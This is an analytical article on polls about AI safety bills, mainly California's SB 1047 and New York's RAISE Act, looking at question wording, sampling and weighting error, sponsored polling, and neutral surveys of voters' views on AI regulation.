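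The party breakdown suggests that the well-known supporters and critics still mattered. Among Democrats, 68% supported the bill but only 50% took the supporters' side on this question. Among Republicans, the figures were 53% and 47%, so the gap between the parties shrank from 15 points to 3. The two best-known critics, Pelosi and Breed, were Democrats, while Musk, a supporter, was by then popular with many Republicans. The pattern fits Zaller's idea that people rely on political leaders to tell them how an unfamiliar issue relates to their values.

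The lists may also have helped the opponents. Astral Codex Ten noted that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, but AIPI's summary of the question does not mention them. The sponsors' May poll found distrust of AI companies, so naming the three might have made some respondents more likely to support the bill.

### One critic, speaking for himself

After the veto, the opinion writer in The Guardian cited the joint poll in reply to charges of bias. The poll is good evidence that majority support did not depend on AIPI choosing every word, and it also counts against the idea that support would collapse as soon as people heard a serious objection.

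It is a weaker reply to the Chamber, which had not agreed to anything. There is no reason to doubt that Ball was a real opponent of SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* still described him as a prominent critic of the bill a year later, after he had worked as an AI adviser in the White House. But he did not represent the technology industry, and his worry that power would become concentrated in a few AI companies was an odd one for the largest of them to campaign on. A business association would probably have insisted on mentioning jobs and investment, which the main question left out.

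The question about endorsers gives a rough idea of how a jointly written question might have turned out, because it included the arguments that the bill would impose burdensome rules, stifle innovation and harm start-ups. Supporters led by 15 points on that question, less than half their 37-point lead on the main question. A question written with the Chamber could plausibly have produced a lead of that size or smaller. The wording would have had to shift the result much further to match the Chamber's own finding of an 18-point lead for opponents.

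Agreement on wording could not fix the poll's other problems. AIPI again relied on volunteers from online panels, and it interviewed them only in English, in a state with many Spanish-speaking voters. The margin of error did improve to 3.5 points, equivalent to that of a simple random sample of about 780 people, up from about 355 in July.

The collaboration also did not make respondents more familiar with the bill. Ball recalled on Rozenshtein and colleagues' podcast that much of the debate had taken place on Twitter and Substack, and that conventional media had covered it late. Most voters had probably followed little of it. Although two specialists considered the question fair, respondents had to judge from a single paragraph whether a board, audits and lawsuits were a sensible answer to a danger that many of them had just read about.

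### Who should regulate AI

The joint poll also included a question on whether California should regulate AI at all. AIPI and the Chamber had each asked a similar question over the summer and got opposite results.

| Poll | Answer favouring state action | Alternative | State action | Alternative chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | California should lead on regulating AI | California should avoid harsh regulations | 57% | 16% |
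| Chamber, August | Policy is best addressed at a state level | Policy is best addressed at a federal level | 25% | 51% |
| Joint poll, September | California should lead if Congress remains inactive | Only the federal government should regulate | 47% | 34% |

In its July question, AIPI asked respondents to choose between the view that California is a centre of innovation "so we should lead on regulating AI" and the view that "overly harsh regulations" could drive companies away. The first appeals to state pride, much like the Chamber's question about how important it was for California to lead the AI industry. The second is hard to accept or reject outright, since a person can want California to lead and also want it to avoid harsh rules. The question did not mention the federal government, and someone who wanted Congress to act instead had no answer to choose. When AIPI announced the result,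 it reported that 57% wanted California to lead but did not mention the line about innovation.

The Chamber's question was more neutral. Respondents chose where policies for "safe and responsible development" of AI were best addressed, and Bold Decision gave no argument for either answer. But respondents had just read about state bureaucrats fining small start-ups and companies taking jobs out of California, which made state policy look bad. The question also left open whether Congress was likely to act. Rosenblatt concluded that Californians wanted the federal government, rather than California, to set AI policy. That goes too far, because people can think a federal law would be best and still prefer a state law to none.

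Colson and Ball's question assumed that Congress would remain inactive, so choosing the federal answer meant accepting that there might be no new law, at least for the time being. The federal answer was also stricter than the Chamber's, since it gave the job "only" to the federal government. But it included an argument in its favour, that separate state laws would create a confusing patchwork and deter innovation. AIPI's release paraphrases the question, so the exact wording may have differed slightly.

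The Chamber's result and the joint poll's could both accurately describe the same public. Suppose that half of voters think AI policy belongs in Washington, but a third of those would accept a California law if Congress did nothing. Then about 33% of voters would insist on federal regulation alone, close to the 34% in the joint poll. This is only an illustration, because neither poll asked the same people both questions. But preferring federal regulation while accepting a state law as a fallback is a common enough view. Newsom expressed something like it in his veto message, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act.

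## Whether samples, dates or answer choices explain the gap

Support for SB 1047 was 62% when Colson and Ball wrote the question and 28% when the Chamber's pollster did. The polls also differed in their samples, weighting, dates and answer choices, so wording can explain only the part of the gap that those differences don't.

### How far chance could go

Two polls that put the same question to different people will rarely get exactly the same result. The standard error of the difference is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. For two simple random samples it is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). With Rosenblatt's figures for the Chamber and AIPI's for the joint poll, that gives:

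√(0.28 × 0.72 / 1,005 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 1,018) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

If both polls had measured the same opinion, chance would produce a gap of more than two standard errors about once in 20 tries. The gap here is 34 points, or 16 standard errors, which chance would practically never produce. Chance could plausibly explain a gap that large only if each pollster had interviewed about 14 people.

### What weighting does to precision

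That calculation flatters the polls by treating them as simple random samples, although weighting makes results less precise. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of a result. Because the margin of error grows with the square root of the variance, anyone can work out the design effect from a published margin. AIPI reported 5.2 points for its July poll, and a simple random sample of 1,000 has a margin of 3.1:

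- Design effect: (5.2 / 3.1)² ≈ 2.8
- Effective sample: 1,000 × (3.1 / 5.2)² ≈ 355

| Poll | Interviews | Reported margin | Margin for a simple random sample | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 800 |
| AIPI, July | 1,000 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 355 |
| AIPI, early August | 1,000 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 400 |
| Chamber, August | 1,005 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 1.0 | 1,005 |
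| Joint poll, September | 1,018 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 780 |

The design effect of 2.8 in AIPI's July poll is large. To calculate its margin of error, YouGov used a design effect equal to 1 plus the square of the weights' standard deviation, where the average weight is 1. The standard deviation in its poll for Economic Security Project Action was 0.37, which gives a design effect of 1.14. By that formula, the standard deviation of AIPI's July weights would have been about 1.3, larger than the average weight. AIPI listed the same weighting variables in July and September, so the September sample probably looked more like the electorate before weighting, unless AIPI also capped the largest weights.

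The Chamber's poll and the May poll by David Binder Research look the most precise for their size only because their margins of error don't account for weighting. Neither memo mentions any weights. For *Californians and Their Government* (2024), the Public Policy Institute of California interviewed 1,071 likely voters online and reported a margin of 3.7 points with weighting included, which implies a design effect of about 1.5. Applying the same design effect to the Chamber's poll would give a better estimate of its precision, widening its margin from 3.1 points to 3.8.

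Chance does not explain the gap. Even if the Chamber's poll had a design effect of 2.8, the margin of error on the difference between it and AIPI's early-August poll would be about 7 points. The actual difference was 37 points.

The design effect does matter for smaller changes. Between July and early August, AIPI's support figure rose from 59% to 65%. With two simple random samples of 1,000, the margin of error on that difference would be 4.2 points, so the rise would look like a real change in opinion. With effective samples of 355 and 400, the margin is 6.9 points, and the rise could easily be sampling error.

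### "Neutral" and "not sure"

AIPI recorded people without a view on the bill as "not sure", while the Chamber's poll had a "neutral" answer. A neutral answer could mean that someone had considered the bill and taken a middle position, or that they had no view.

On obscure subjects, a "neither" answer mostly seems to mean that the person has no opinion. For *Middle alternatives revisited*, interviewers asked people in Britain about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food, then asked anyone who chose "neither" to explain why. Between three quarters and nine tenths of them had no opinion, and only one or two in ten were neutral. In a second survey, adding an explicit "don't know" option did not reduce the number who chose "neither". The researchers thought people were embarrassed to admit ignorance to an interviewer. That motive should be weaker in an online poll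 like the Chamber's, but it still seems reasonable to treat its 26% as mostly undecided.

The simplest way to put the polls on the same footing is to divide support by support plus opposition:

| Poll | Support | Oppose | Neither | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| AIPI, early August | 65% | 25% | 10% | 72% |
| Chamber, August | 28% | 46% | 26% | 38% |
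| Joint poll, September | 62% | 25% | 13% | 71% |

AIPI's apparent rise over the summer becomes, if anything, a slight fall. The gap with the Chamber's poll stays above 30 points. It shrinks from 37 points to 34 for the early-August poll and from 34 to 33 for the joint poll, but grows from 31 to 37 for the July poll.

This method assumes that people in the middle would split like everyone else if pressed to choose a side. The classic experiments summarised in *Middle alternatives revisited* give that some support. Schuman and Presser found that a middle option drew people about equally from both sides, though other researchers found modest shifts in no consistent direction.

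The conclusion does not depend on this assumption. If all of the Chamber's neutral respondents had been supporters, support would have been 54%, still 11 points below AIPI's figure from the week before. If everyone who took no side in AIPI's poll had been an opponent, opposition would have been 35%, compared with 46% in the Chamber's poll.

### Dates, populations and modes

The dates are unlikely to explain the gap, because only four days separated AIPI's early-August poll from the Chamber's, and Wiener did not amend the bill until both were over. If voters had really changed their minds, more than a third of California's voters would have had to stop supporting the bill within about a week, and most of them would have had to support it again by the end of the month, when AIPI found 70% support. Support was still at 56.9% in the university poll, which USC's *State poll* (2024) dates to 12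 to 25 September.

The populations were also similar. The Chamber's poll, the joint poll (62% support) and the May poll (77% support) all covered only likely voters. The choice between phone and web doesn't explain much either, because AIPI and Bold Decision both interviewed people online.

The mix of people in one poll is also unlikely to explain the gap. In the July breakdown from AIPI (2024), support was lowest among Black respondents, at 43%, and Republicans, at 44%. Weighting changes how much each group counts, but an average can't fall below the lowest figure that goes into it. Some narrower group, such as older Republican men, may have been less supportive, but no plausible sample of the state would consist only of them.

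The party mix of the sample made little difference to overall support in AIPI's early-August poll. The bill was supported by 72% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans. A sample split evenly between the two parties would not represent California, but it would still have shown 64.5% support, compared with the published 65%.

Poll results on other subjects are more sensitive to the sample's demographic mix, but not enough to explain a gap this large. Good Authority, a political science website, reweighted a 2024 presidential poll to match the demographics of three past electorates. Kamala Harris's lead rose from 6 points to between 7.3 and 9, depending on the electorate used.

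### What weighting to past vote can and cannot fix

AIPI weighted its July and September samples to the 2020 election results, a method that makes each Trump voter count for more when a sample has too few of them. This corrects a known problem. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) found that polls understated Republican support in three consecutive presidential elections. For example, if four fifths of a sample voted Democratic when the true share was two thirds, and 72% of Democratic voters and 57% of Republican voters supported the bill, weighting would lower the overall result from 69% to 67%.

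The method has limits even for this purpose, because some people misremember or misreport how they voted and the electorate changes between elections. AAPOR concluded that the gains depended heavily on how pollsters measured past votes and allowed for such changes. The adjustment is also small for most questions. *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* reports that when Pew Research Center, a large non-partisan polling organisation, adopted the method in 2025, 182 of 184 estimates in two surveys moved by a point or less. Pew was already weighting by party, though, so other pollsters may see larger effects.

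Weighting by past vote cannot correct for differences between people who voted the same way. Trump voters who join an online panel may be more comfortable with technology than those who don't, or more suspicious of it, and pollsters could not tell which from election results.

This kind of error can be very large. Metrick and Wang (2026), in *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, studied the Cooperative Election Study, a very large online survey of American voters. Even after accounting for age, gender, race, education and place, their estimates understated the Republican share of the vote by an average of 16 to 18 points across congressional districts. They could largely correct the 2024 estimates by measuring the 2020 error against election results, but the polls on SB 1047 have no such results to check against.

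According to *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), the same survey would have needed about 130,000 respondents in Pennsylvania to be as accurate on the 2024 presidential vote as a random sample of 1,000. It had 2,503, which made it about as accurate as a random sample of 19. That is close to the sample size of 14 per poll at which chance could explain the gap over SB 1047.

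But the comparison is less damaging than it looks. That survey's error was in the presidential vote, which is closely tied to people's willingness to answer, while opinion on SB 1047 was only loosely tied to the vote. In July, when AIPI found its widest party divide, Democrats were 27 points more likely than Republicans to support the bill. A sample with 17 points too many Democrats and 17 too few Republicans would therefore overstate support by 0.17 × 27, or less than 5 points. Bias of this kind also tends to push polls in the same direction. It could easily make two online polls wrong together, but it would have to work very differently in each to drive them 37 points apart.

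Some people in online panels also click through surveys without reading them. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 5.8 points in samples of online volunteers, compared with 2.6 in panels recruited at random. About 8% of the volunteers answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions. If 8% of AIPI's early-August sample had automatically supported the bill, removing them would lower support from 65% to (65 − 8) / 92, or 62%. The same habit would have raised support in the Chamber's online poll too, so it is a poor explanation for that poll's 28% support.

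### How much is left for wording

AIPI's early-August poll and the Chamber's differ by 37 points. A deliberately pessimistic calculation subtracts 3 points for the different answer choices, 7 for chance, 5 for a badly unbalanced party mix and 3 for automatic supporters who appeared only in AIPI's sample. That leaves 19 points as a rough minimum for the effect of wording.

Metrick and Wang cite research showing that the total error in election polls is about twice what the reported margins imply. Doubling both polls' margins is a cruder method, but it gives nearly the same answer. AIPI's figure could then be as low as 55% and the Chamber's as high as 34%, which still leaves a gap of 21 points.

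Both calculations require every error to be near its maximum and to widen the gap, which is unlikely. Only the 3 points for answer choices were measured, and the other errors could equally have narrowed the gap. Wording therefore probably accounts for 30 points or more of the gap, if "wording" includes the Chamber's earlier question about investment and 11 million jobs as well as its description of the bill.

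The same reasoning leaves less for question wording to explain in other comparisons. Among people who took a side, support was 87% in YouGov's national poll and 71% in the joint poll, which began the day YouGov's ended. Some of that gap may be a real difference between national and Californian opinion. By the same measure, support was 75%, 72% and 71% in AIPI's July, early-August and joint polls, and chance alone could explain these small differences.

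Other surveys cannot establish the exact size of the effect, because it varies so much with the subject. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) asked Americans about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 69.1% when the question gave the case for a pause and 65.9% when it gave the critics' view. The difference was only about 3 points, but neither version misdescribed the pause the way the Chamber's question misdescribed the bill.

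An exact measurement would need both SB 1047 questions in one survey. The pollster would draw a single sample, give AIPI's question to a random half and the Chamber's to the other half, and offer everyone the same answers on the same days. Recruitment and weighting would then be the same for both groups, and their members would differ only by chance. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on a gap like the one between the joint poll and the Chamber's would be about 6 points before any weighting, small enough to detect a 30-point effect. Asking a random half of each group the question about jobs first would show how much of the effect came from that question and how much from the description of the bill.

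Randomly splitting the sample and asking each half one question would work better than asking everyone both, since people who had just supported the bill might hesitate to oppose it a minute later. The split would not show what Californians as a whole thought, because both halves would share any bias in the panel. But it would have cost little more than the polls AIPI and the Chamber each paid for, which had about a thousand interviews apiece.

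## Polling on New York's RAISE Act

Beacon Research interviewed 1,002 registered New York voters online from 15 to 20 May 2025 and found that 84% supported the RAISE Act and 8% opposed it. No major poll on California's SB 1047 had found support that high. Net support for the RAISE Act was 76 points, 10 points above YouGov's national result for SB 1047. A business group had published its own hostile poll on the California bill, but no opponent of the RAISE Act appears to have published one, and supporters were still citing the 84% figure months later.

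### The missing questionnaire

Matthew Shelter, the head of Beacon Research, announced the results himself in *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul’s Approval Surges* (Shelter, 2025). He gave nearly twenty percentages but not the wording of any question, and there appears to be no public questionnaire or topline. He also did not name a client, though AAPOR's disclosure rules call for both the question wording and the client's name. The article is labeled "sponsored content" at the end, so somebody presumably paid to publish it, but possibly not whoever paid for the interviews.

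Shelter's own description of the bill is the closest thing to a question, and it follows the text that David Binder Research used in California a year earlier. Shelter wrote that companies would have to test their most advanced systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if the tests found serious threats, or be "held accountable" by the Attorney General. Its examples of catastrophe were disruptions to the power grid and "automated criminal activity". If Beacon read respondents something similar, they heard nothing about the bill's costs or the objections to it.

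They would also have heard about a milder bill than the one the legislature passed. According to TechRepublic's *New York's RAISE Act* (2025), the bill targeted disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage, including through chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Shelter left out the weapons, the size of the harm, the fines, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

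Only 8% of Beacon's respondents took neither side, compared with 22% in AIPI's July 2024 poll, which gave arguments for and against SB 1047. Eight percent is low for an obscure bill, and may mean that Beacon's question contained no serious objection or made "not sure" hard to choose. This is a guess that only the questionnaire could confirm.

Support above 80% is not unusual when New Yorkers hear about an attractive proposal and no drawback. Siena College Research Institute (2025) found that 82% of registered voters supported making subscriptions easy to cancel and 81% supported free school meals, in interviews that ended the day Beacon's began. Only 41% supported spending $10 million on the legal fees of state employees who faced federal retaliation, though that proposal was also much more partisan. Beacon found 86% support for Governor Hochul's plan to cut car insurance rates, as amNewYork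 reported.

### An appeal to legislators

Shelter's article came out on 9 June 2025, three days before Gounardes (2025) announced the vote in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. Shelter had long polled for the committee that works to elect Democrats to the State Assembly. He called the results "a political opportunity" and told legislators that voters would reward them for passing the bill.

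His evidence was that 64% of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the RAISE Act, while 4% said they would be less likely. When AIPI asked Californians a similar question about SB 1047, only 38% said they would be more likely. Neither result is a good forecast of votes. Someone who has just approved of a bill will think better of a candidate who agrees, but on election day they will also weigh the candidate's party, record and other positions.

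More of Beacon's respondents supported the bill than believed it would make families safer. Shelter reported that 60% believed it would and 9% thought it would not. At least 24% of respondents, more than a quarter of the bill's supporters, must therefore have supported it without saying that it would make families safer.

Shelter also wrote that job approval for Hochul, who would have to decide whether to sign the bill, had "jumped" to 54%, with 41% disapproving. He attributed this partly to an agenda of "safety, stability, and economic fairness" that the RAISE Act would fit, but he gave no earlier figure to show a jump. Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025) found 50% approving and 46% disapproving, with the same 70% approval among Democrats, and described her ratings as "Little Changed" in its headline. Chance could explain the 4-point difference in approval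 between the two polls, but the claim that her popularity was surging is much less well supported by the evidence.

### Do the subgroup figures add up?

A poll's overall result should equal the average of its subgroup results, weighted by each group's share of the sample. Shelter reported support by race, party and region but not the size of each group. The group sizes in Siena's poll are a reasonable substitute, because Siena surveyed the same population at almost the same time and weighted its sample to match census estimates and party registration.

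| Breakdown | Support in Beacon's poll | Assumed share of voters | Implied overall support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | White 90%, Black 97%, Hispanic 79% | 67%, 15%, 11% | 90% |
| Party | Democrats 87%, Republicans 82%, unaffiliated 71% | 49%, 22%, 28% | 81% |
| Region | New York City 87%, suburbs 82%, upstate 83% | 39%, 26%, 35% | 84% |

The regional figures fit the published 84%. The party figures come out 3 points low, which could simply mean that Beacon had fewer unaffiliated voters than Siena had independents and members of small parties. The racial figures are harder to reconcile. The three groups make up 93% of Siena's sample, so their average is:

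(0.67 × 90 + 0.15 × 97 + 0.11 × 79) / 0.93 ≈ 90%

For the overall result to be 84%, only about 7% of the remaining voters, including Asian Americans, could have supported the bill. That is not believable, because every group Shelter listed supported it by a wide margin. Different shares of white, Black and Hispanic voters do not explain the 84% figure either. If white and Black voters were in the same ratio as in Siena's sample, Hispanic voters would have to make up almost 60% of the three groups to bring the average down to 84%.

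Sampling error cannot explain the mismatch, because the subgroups and the total come from the same interviews. The figure for white voters may be a misprint, since a figure of 82% would bring the average of the three groups to 84%. Alternatively, Shelter may have left undecided voters out of the racial breakdown. Among respondents who took a side, support was 84 / (84 + 8), or 91%, close to the 90% that the racial figures imply. Both explanations are speculative. The mismatch is no reason to doubt that a large majority gave a favourable answer, but the racial figures are too uncertain to quote without the full results.

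### From "the RAISE Act" to "the bill's goals"

Campaigners cited the 84% figure in a petition after the legislature passed the bill. Care2's *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act* opens with the same phrase as Shelter's article, "As artificial intelligence races ahead", and repeats his description of the bill almost word for word. The petition may have been copied from the article, or both may have drawn on the same campaign material. The overlap hints at a link between the poll and the campaign for the bill, but does not show who commissioned the poll.

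Shelter had written that 84% of New Yorkers "support" the Act. The petition's author changed this to 84% who "support the bill's goals", both in the petition and in the letter that signers were to send to Hochul. The letter also circulated as a separate online form. The new wording is more cautious, and it is probably the fairer summary if respondents heard only Shelter's description. A goal such as preventing catastrophes is easier to support than a particular set of rules and fines. But the new claim is harder to test, since Shelter had reported no question about goals. Both versions also described registered voters as "New Yorkers".

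In a later version of the letter, with the subject line "Don't Water Down the RAISE Act", Care2 users asked Hochul to keep the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass death or billions of dollars in damage. They again cited the 84%, but the poll could not support this request because Shelter's description did not mention the ban. Someone could support testing and safeguards and still accept the changes that Hochul was considering.

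Journalists reported the result with even less detail. In October, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* said that polling showed 84% of New Yorkers backing the legislation, but did not name the pollster. In late November, TechRepublic reported "strong support among New Yorkers" without giving a figure or source. Readers of either article could not easily have learned that the evidence was a single poll announced in sponsored content.

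Some of the bill's supporters argued for it without citing the polling figure. Bores and Spence (2025), in *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, compared the bill to building codes and lead inspections. In December, more than a hundred New York parents wrote Hochul a letter, which Tech Oversight (2025) published. Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media, and they based their argument on that experience.

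### The campaign against the bill

Trade associations and technology groups sent legislators and Hochul legal and economic arguments. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) argued for the trade association NetChoice that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models and set vague standards such as "unreasonable risk". He also argued that requiring companies to describe how they would reduce possible harms was compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Two days before the vote, AI Alliance (2025), which represents developers and researchers who work on open models, warned legislative leaders that the bill would weaken New York as a centre of AI. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and other groups made a similar case in R Street's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, pointing to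 more than 2,000 AI start-ups in the state. None of these groups cited a poll in their letters.

The American Innovators Network (AIN), a coalition of start-ups and venture capital firms that includes Andreessen Horowitz, took its argument to the public. City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported in June that AIN planned to spend more than $100,000 on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork. Transformer found that AIN had gone well beyond that, with lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. One contract provided for "grassroots mobilization" through petitions, social media and community outreach.

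Transformer also reported that AIN had spent almost $60,000 on Google ads, which had appeared more than 6 million times since late June. AIN spent another $57,000 to $70,000 on Facebook ads, which appeared about 2 million times. One person may account for many of these appearances. Some of the Facebook ads offered a form letter to send to Hochul, much as the bill's supporters were doing on Care2.

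American Innovators Network (AIN) warned on its campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, that "hundreds of thousands" of jobs were at risk and that the bill would "crush small startups". The California Chamber of Commerce's poll question had the same themes, but AIN at least told readers that the bill had a $100 million threshold. It argued that the threshold covered a company's spending over its whole life, so "every startup will eventually be covered". That does not follow, because a startup that builds its products on other companies' models may never spend close to $100 million on training. AIN's more serious objection was that the bill could cover a distilled model, which is trained on the output of a larger one, even if it cost only $5 million to make.

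American Innovators Network (AIN) also collected phone numbers through its campaign page and *Stop the RAISE Act*, where visitors could agree to receive recurring text messages, including automated ones. No copy of these texts seems to be public, so their content is unclear, as is the number of people who received them. Sending campaign messages to people who signed up for them is not push polling.

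Advertising continued almost until Hochul's decision. The AI Alliance ran ads on Meta's platforms from 23 November under the title "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth", according to The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. The ads cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than 2 million people. The Verge asked several of the Alliance's member universities whether they knew of the campaign but got no comment. Meanwhile Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was campaigning against Bores, who was running for Congress.

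### Why New York had no rival poll

Opponents have not explained why they did not publish a poll, so any reason must be inferred from the circumstances. Lack of money was probably not the reason, since AIN spent over $100,000 on digital advertising alone, an amount that would normally cover an online survey of a thousand people. Timing is at best a partial explanation, because opponents had only three days between Shelter's article and the final vote but then had six months to influence Hochul.

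Hochul's powers may have mattered more. Newsom could only sign or veto SB 1047, so the bill's opponents needed to give him a reason to veto it. In New York, as Transformer explained, the governor can ask for amendments after a bill has passed, and insiders thought a veto unlikely. Companies that wanted a weaker law could therefore negotiate over its text, and a poll showing that voters disliked the whole bill would have been less useful to them. The outcome fits this explanation. Hochul first proposed replacing the bill with the wording of California's weaker law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The American Innovators Network welcomed her amendments in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, though it still worried about a patchwork of state laws.

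Opponents may also have doubted that a poll would help them. The California Chamber of Commerce had worded its question against SB 1047 and still not found a majority opposed to the bill. New Yorkers were not obviously friendlier to the industry. Siena Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* found that they judged the technology's disadvantages too great by 43% to 37%. Only one side's result became public in New York, but an industry group could have commissioned a private poll and withheld a result it disliked.

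Opponents of the RAISE Act also had less polling to answer than opponents of SB 1047 did. In California, AIPI and the bill's sponsors had released a series of polls, which the state's political press covered. Supporters of the RAISE Act had one result, which circulated mostly in their own petitions and letters. Opponents could ignore it with little risk, whereas a rival poll would have drawn attention to the subject and given reporters a reason to compare the questions. Such a comparison had made the wording of the Chamber's question a news story in California. Without one in New York, nobody seems to have pressed Beacon to publish the wording of its own question.

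## Surveys by bodies with no side in the bill fights

The only published poll on the RAISE Act did not include its questionnaire, so the nearest check on opinion in New York is a survey that did not mention the bill. California has several such surveys, from universities, research institutes and polling firms that neither backed nor opposed the frontier AI bills. They found that hardly anyone named AI as the state's biggest problem, but that most Californians wanted safety rules for AI companies, which fits AIPI's results better than the Chamber of Commerce's.

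### Carnegie's questions on safety

Carnegie California, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think tank, ran the most detailed of these surveys. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 1,601 adults whom YouGov interviewed in English or Spanish between 27 June and 24 July 2025. The margin of error was 3.4 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 830 people. The interviews ended two months before Newsom signed SB 53, and Carnegie published the results ten days after the signing.

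Carnegie takes no institutional positions on policy, but its scholars had contributed to the report that Wiener drew on for SB 53. The survey's advisers came from government, universities, companies and advocacy groups, but Carnegie's team made the final decisions on the questions. A grant from the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network supported the work.

The team came closest to polling on a bill when it asked whether the government should make AI companies run safety tests on their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm. Seventy-seven per cent agreed, including 57% who agreed strongly. The paper's text does not divide the other 23% into those who disagreed and those who had no opinion.

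David Binder Research had found the same 77% for SB 1047's sponsors a year earlier, with 55% strongly in favour. Carnegie's question, at least as the paper gives it, did not mention biological weapons or power cuts, so the sponsors may not have needed such frightening examples to get a large majority. But neither question mentioned a cost, and Carnegie's asked people whether they agreed with a statement, which tends to raise reported support. The matching results suggest that the sponsors' sample was not unusual, but they don't show how many people would still have supported the bill after hearing the case against it.

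Another of Carnegie's statements, that safety should take priority over innovation, did name something people might have to give up. Of those surveyed, 53% strongly agreed and only 3% strongly disagreed. Even among Republicans, 46% strongly agreed, compared with 60% of Democrats. "Innovation" is abstract, though, and people might answer differently if the statement named a local employer instead.

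In the same survey, 66% of Californians called AI important to the state's economic growth and competitiveness, and 22% called it unimportant. The Chamber's pollster had found that 80% thought it important for California to lead the AI industry, but had first told them about 11 million possible jobs. So most people already had a reason to favour safety rules and a reason to worry about driving the industry away, and a pollster could remind them of either.

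Carnegie found less support than AIPI had for a public computing cluster like the one in both California bills. Its question described the cluster favourably, with the goal of making AI "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable for all", but only 45% were in favour, compared with 54% in AIPI's July 2024 poll.

### State or national rules

Carnegie's question on safety tests did not specify whether "the government" meant state or federal. In April 2026, DHM Research, a nonpartisan polling firm, asked 500 California residents online to choose between state and national rules. In the *DHM California Pulse Survey* (2026), 42% said that California "should lead in setting AI rules, even if they differ from national standards", 38% wanted mostly national rules "to avoid a patchwork of state laws", and 20% were unsure. The margin of error on the difference between the first two answers is about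 8 points, so they are effectively tied.

The tie is closer to the joint poll's 47% to 34% for state action than to the Chamber's 51% to 25% for federal action. DHM asked its question without any premise about Congress and without first describing a state law in hostile terms.

Between 28 July and 12 August 2025, Politico and two research centres at the University of California, Berkeley, asked 1,445 registered voters whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. The margin of error was 2.6 points. According to *California Republicans trust tech companies as much as Trump on AI* (2025), 58% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats trusted American tech companies to make "good policy decisions" about the development and regulation of AI, and 59% of Republicans trusted the federal government to do so. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to trust the state government. Among voters overall,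 no more than 50% trusted either government or either party. The article gives no figure for people without an opinion.

People who distrust companies therefore do not necessarily trust a regulator. TechEquity, an advocacy group and so not a neutral source, found the same problem in its *2025 California AI Compass* (2025). Seventy percent of respondents wanted government safeguards against the most common harms from AI, but only 35% trusted the state government to control the technology, while 59% did not. Slightly fewer, 32%, trusted the federal government, and 64% did not. This distrust of government may help explain why AIPI found less support for SB 1047's new oversight division than for the bill's safety measures.

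The party differences may also be recent. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Results from 2025 and 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how each party's voters saw the industry during the fight over SB 1047.

### Strong support is more telling than total support

DHM also asked about three proposals for regulating AI companies, without mentioning any drawbacks. The table compares the results with Carnegie's and with the highest results from the bill polls. A dash means the source gives no figure.

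| Proposal | Pollster or commissioner | Support | Strong support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban sexual deepfakes made without consent | DHM Research | 85% | 74% | 10% |
| Label political ads made or altered with AI | DHM Research | 85% | 66% | 10% |
| Disclose the data used to train AI | DHM Research | 84% | 61% | 10% |
| Protect whistleblowers at tech companies | Carnegie | 79% | 60% | 8% |
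| Require safety tests and plans | Carnegie | 77% | 57% | – |
| SB 1047's safety duties, May 2024 | David Binder Research | 77% | 55% | – |
| SB 1047, national poll | YouGov | 78% | 54% | 12% |
| RAISE Act | Beacon Research | 84% | – | 8% |

The three DHM proposals have little in common, yet total support for each was almost identical and about the same as Beacon reported for the RAISE Act. Support of around 80% seems to be normal for an AI rule when the question mentions no drawbacks. The sponsors' and Beacon's figures are therefore believable as answers to the questions asked, but they are much weaker evidence of support for those particular bills.

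Strong support varied more, from 74% for the deepfake ban to between 54% and 57% for safety tests or SB 1047. The surveys covered different populations, so a difference of a few points means little, but a gap of 17 to 20 points is harder to dismiss. People could easily picture the harm from a deepfake. Measures to prevent an AI-enabled catastrophe were popular too, but fewer people felt strongly about them.

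### Where AI ranks among voters' problems

Before asking about AI, DHM asked, "What is the most important problem facing California today?" The cost of living came first at 32%, followed by housing affordability at 15% and homelessness at 14%. AI does not appear in the results, which list even traffic and education, each below 1%. DHM counted 3% of answers under "other", so at most 3% could have named AI.

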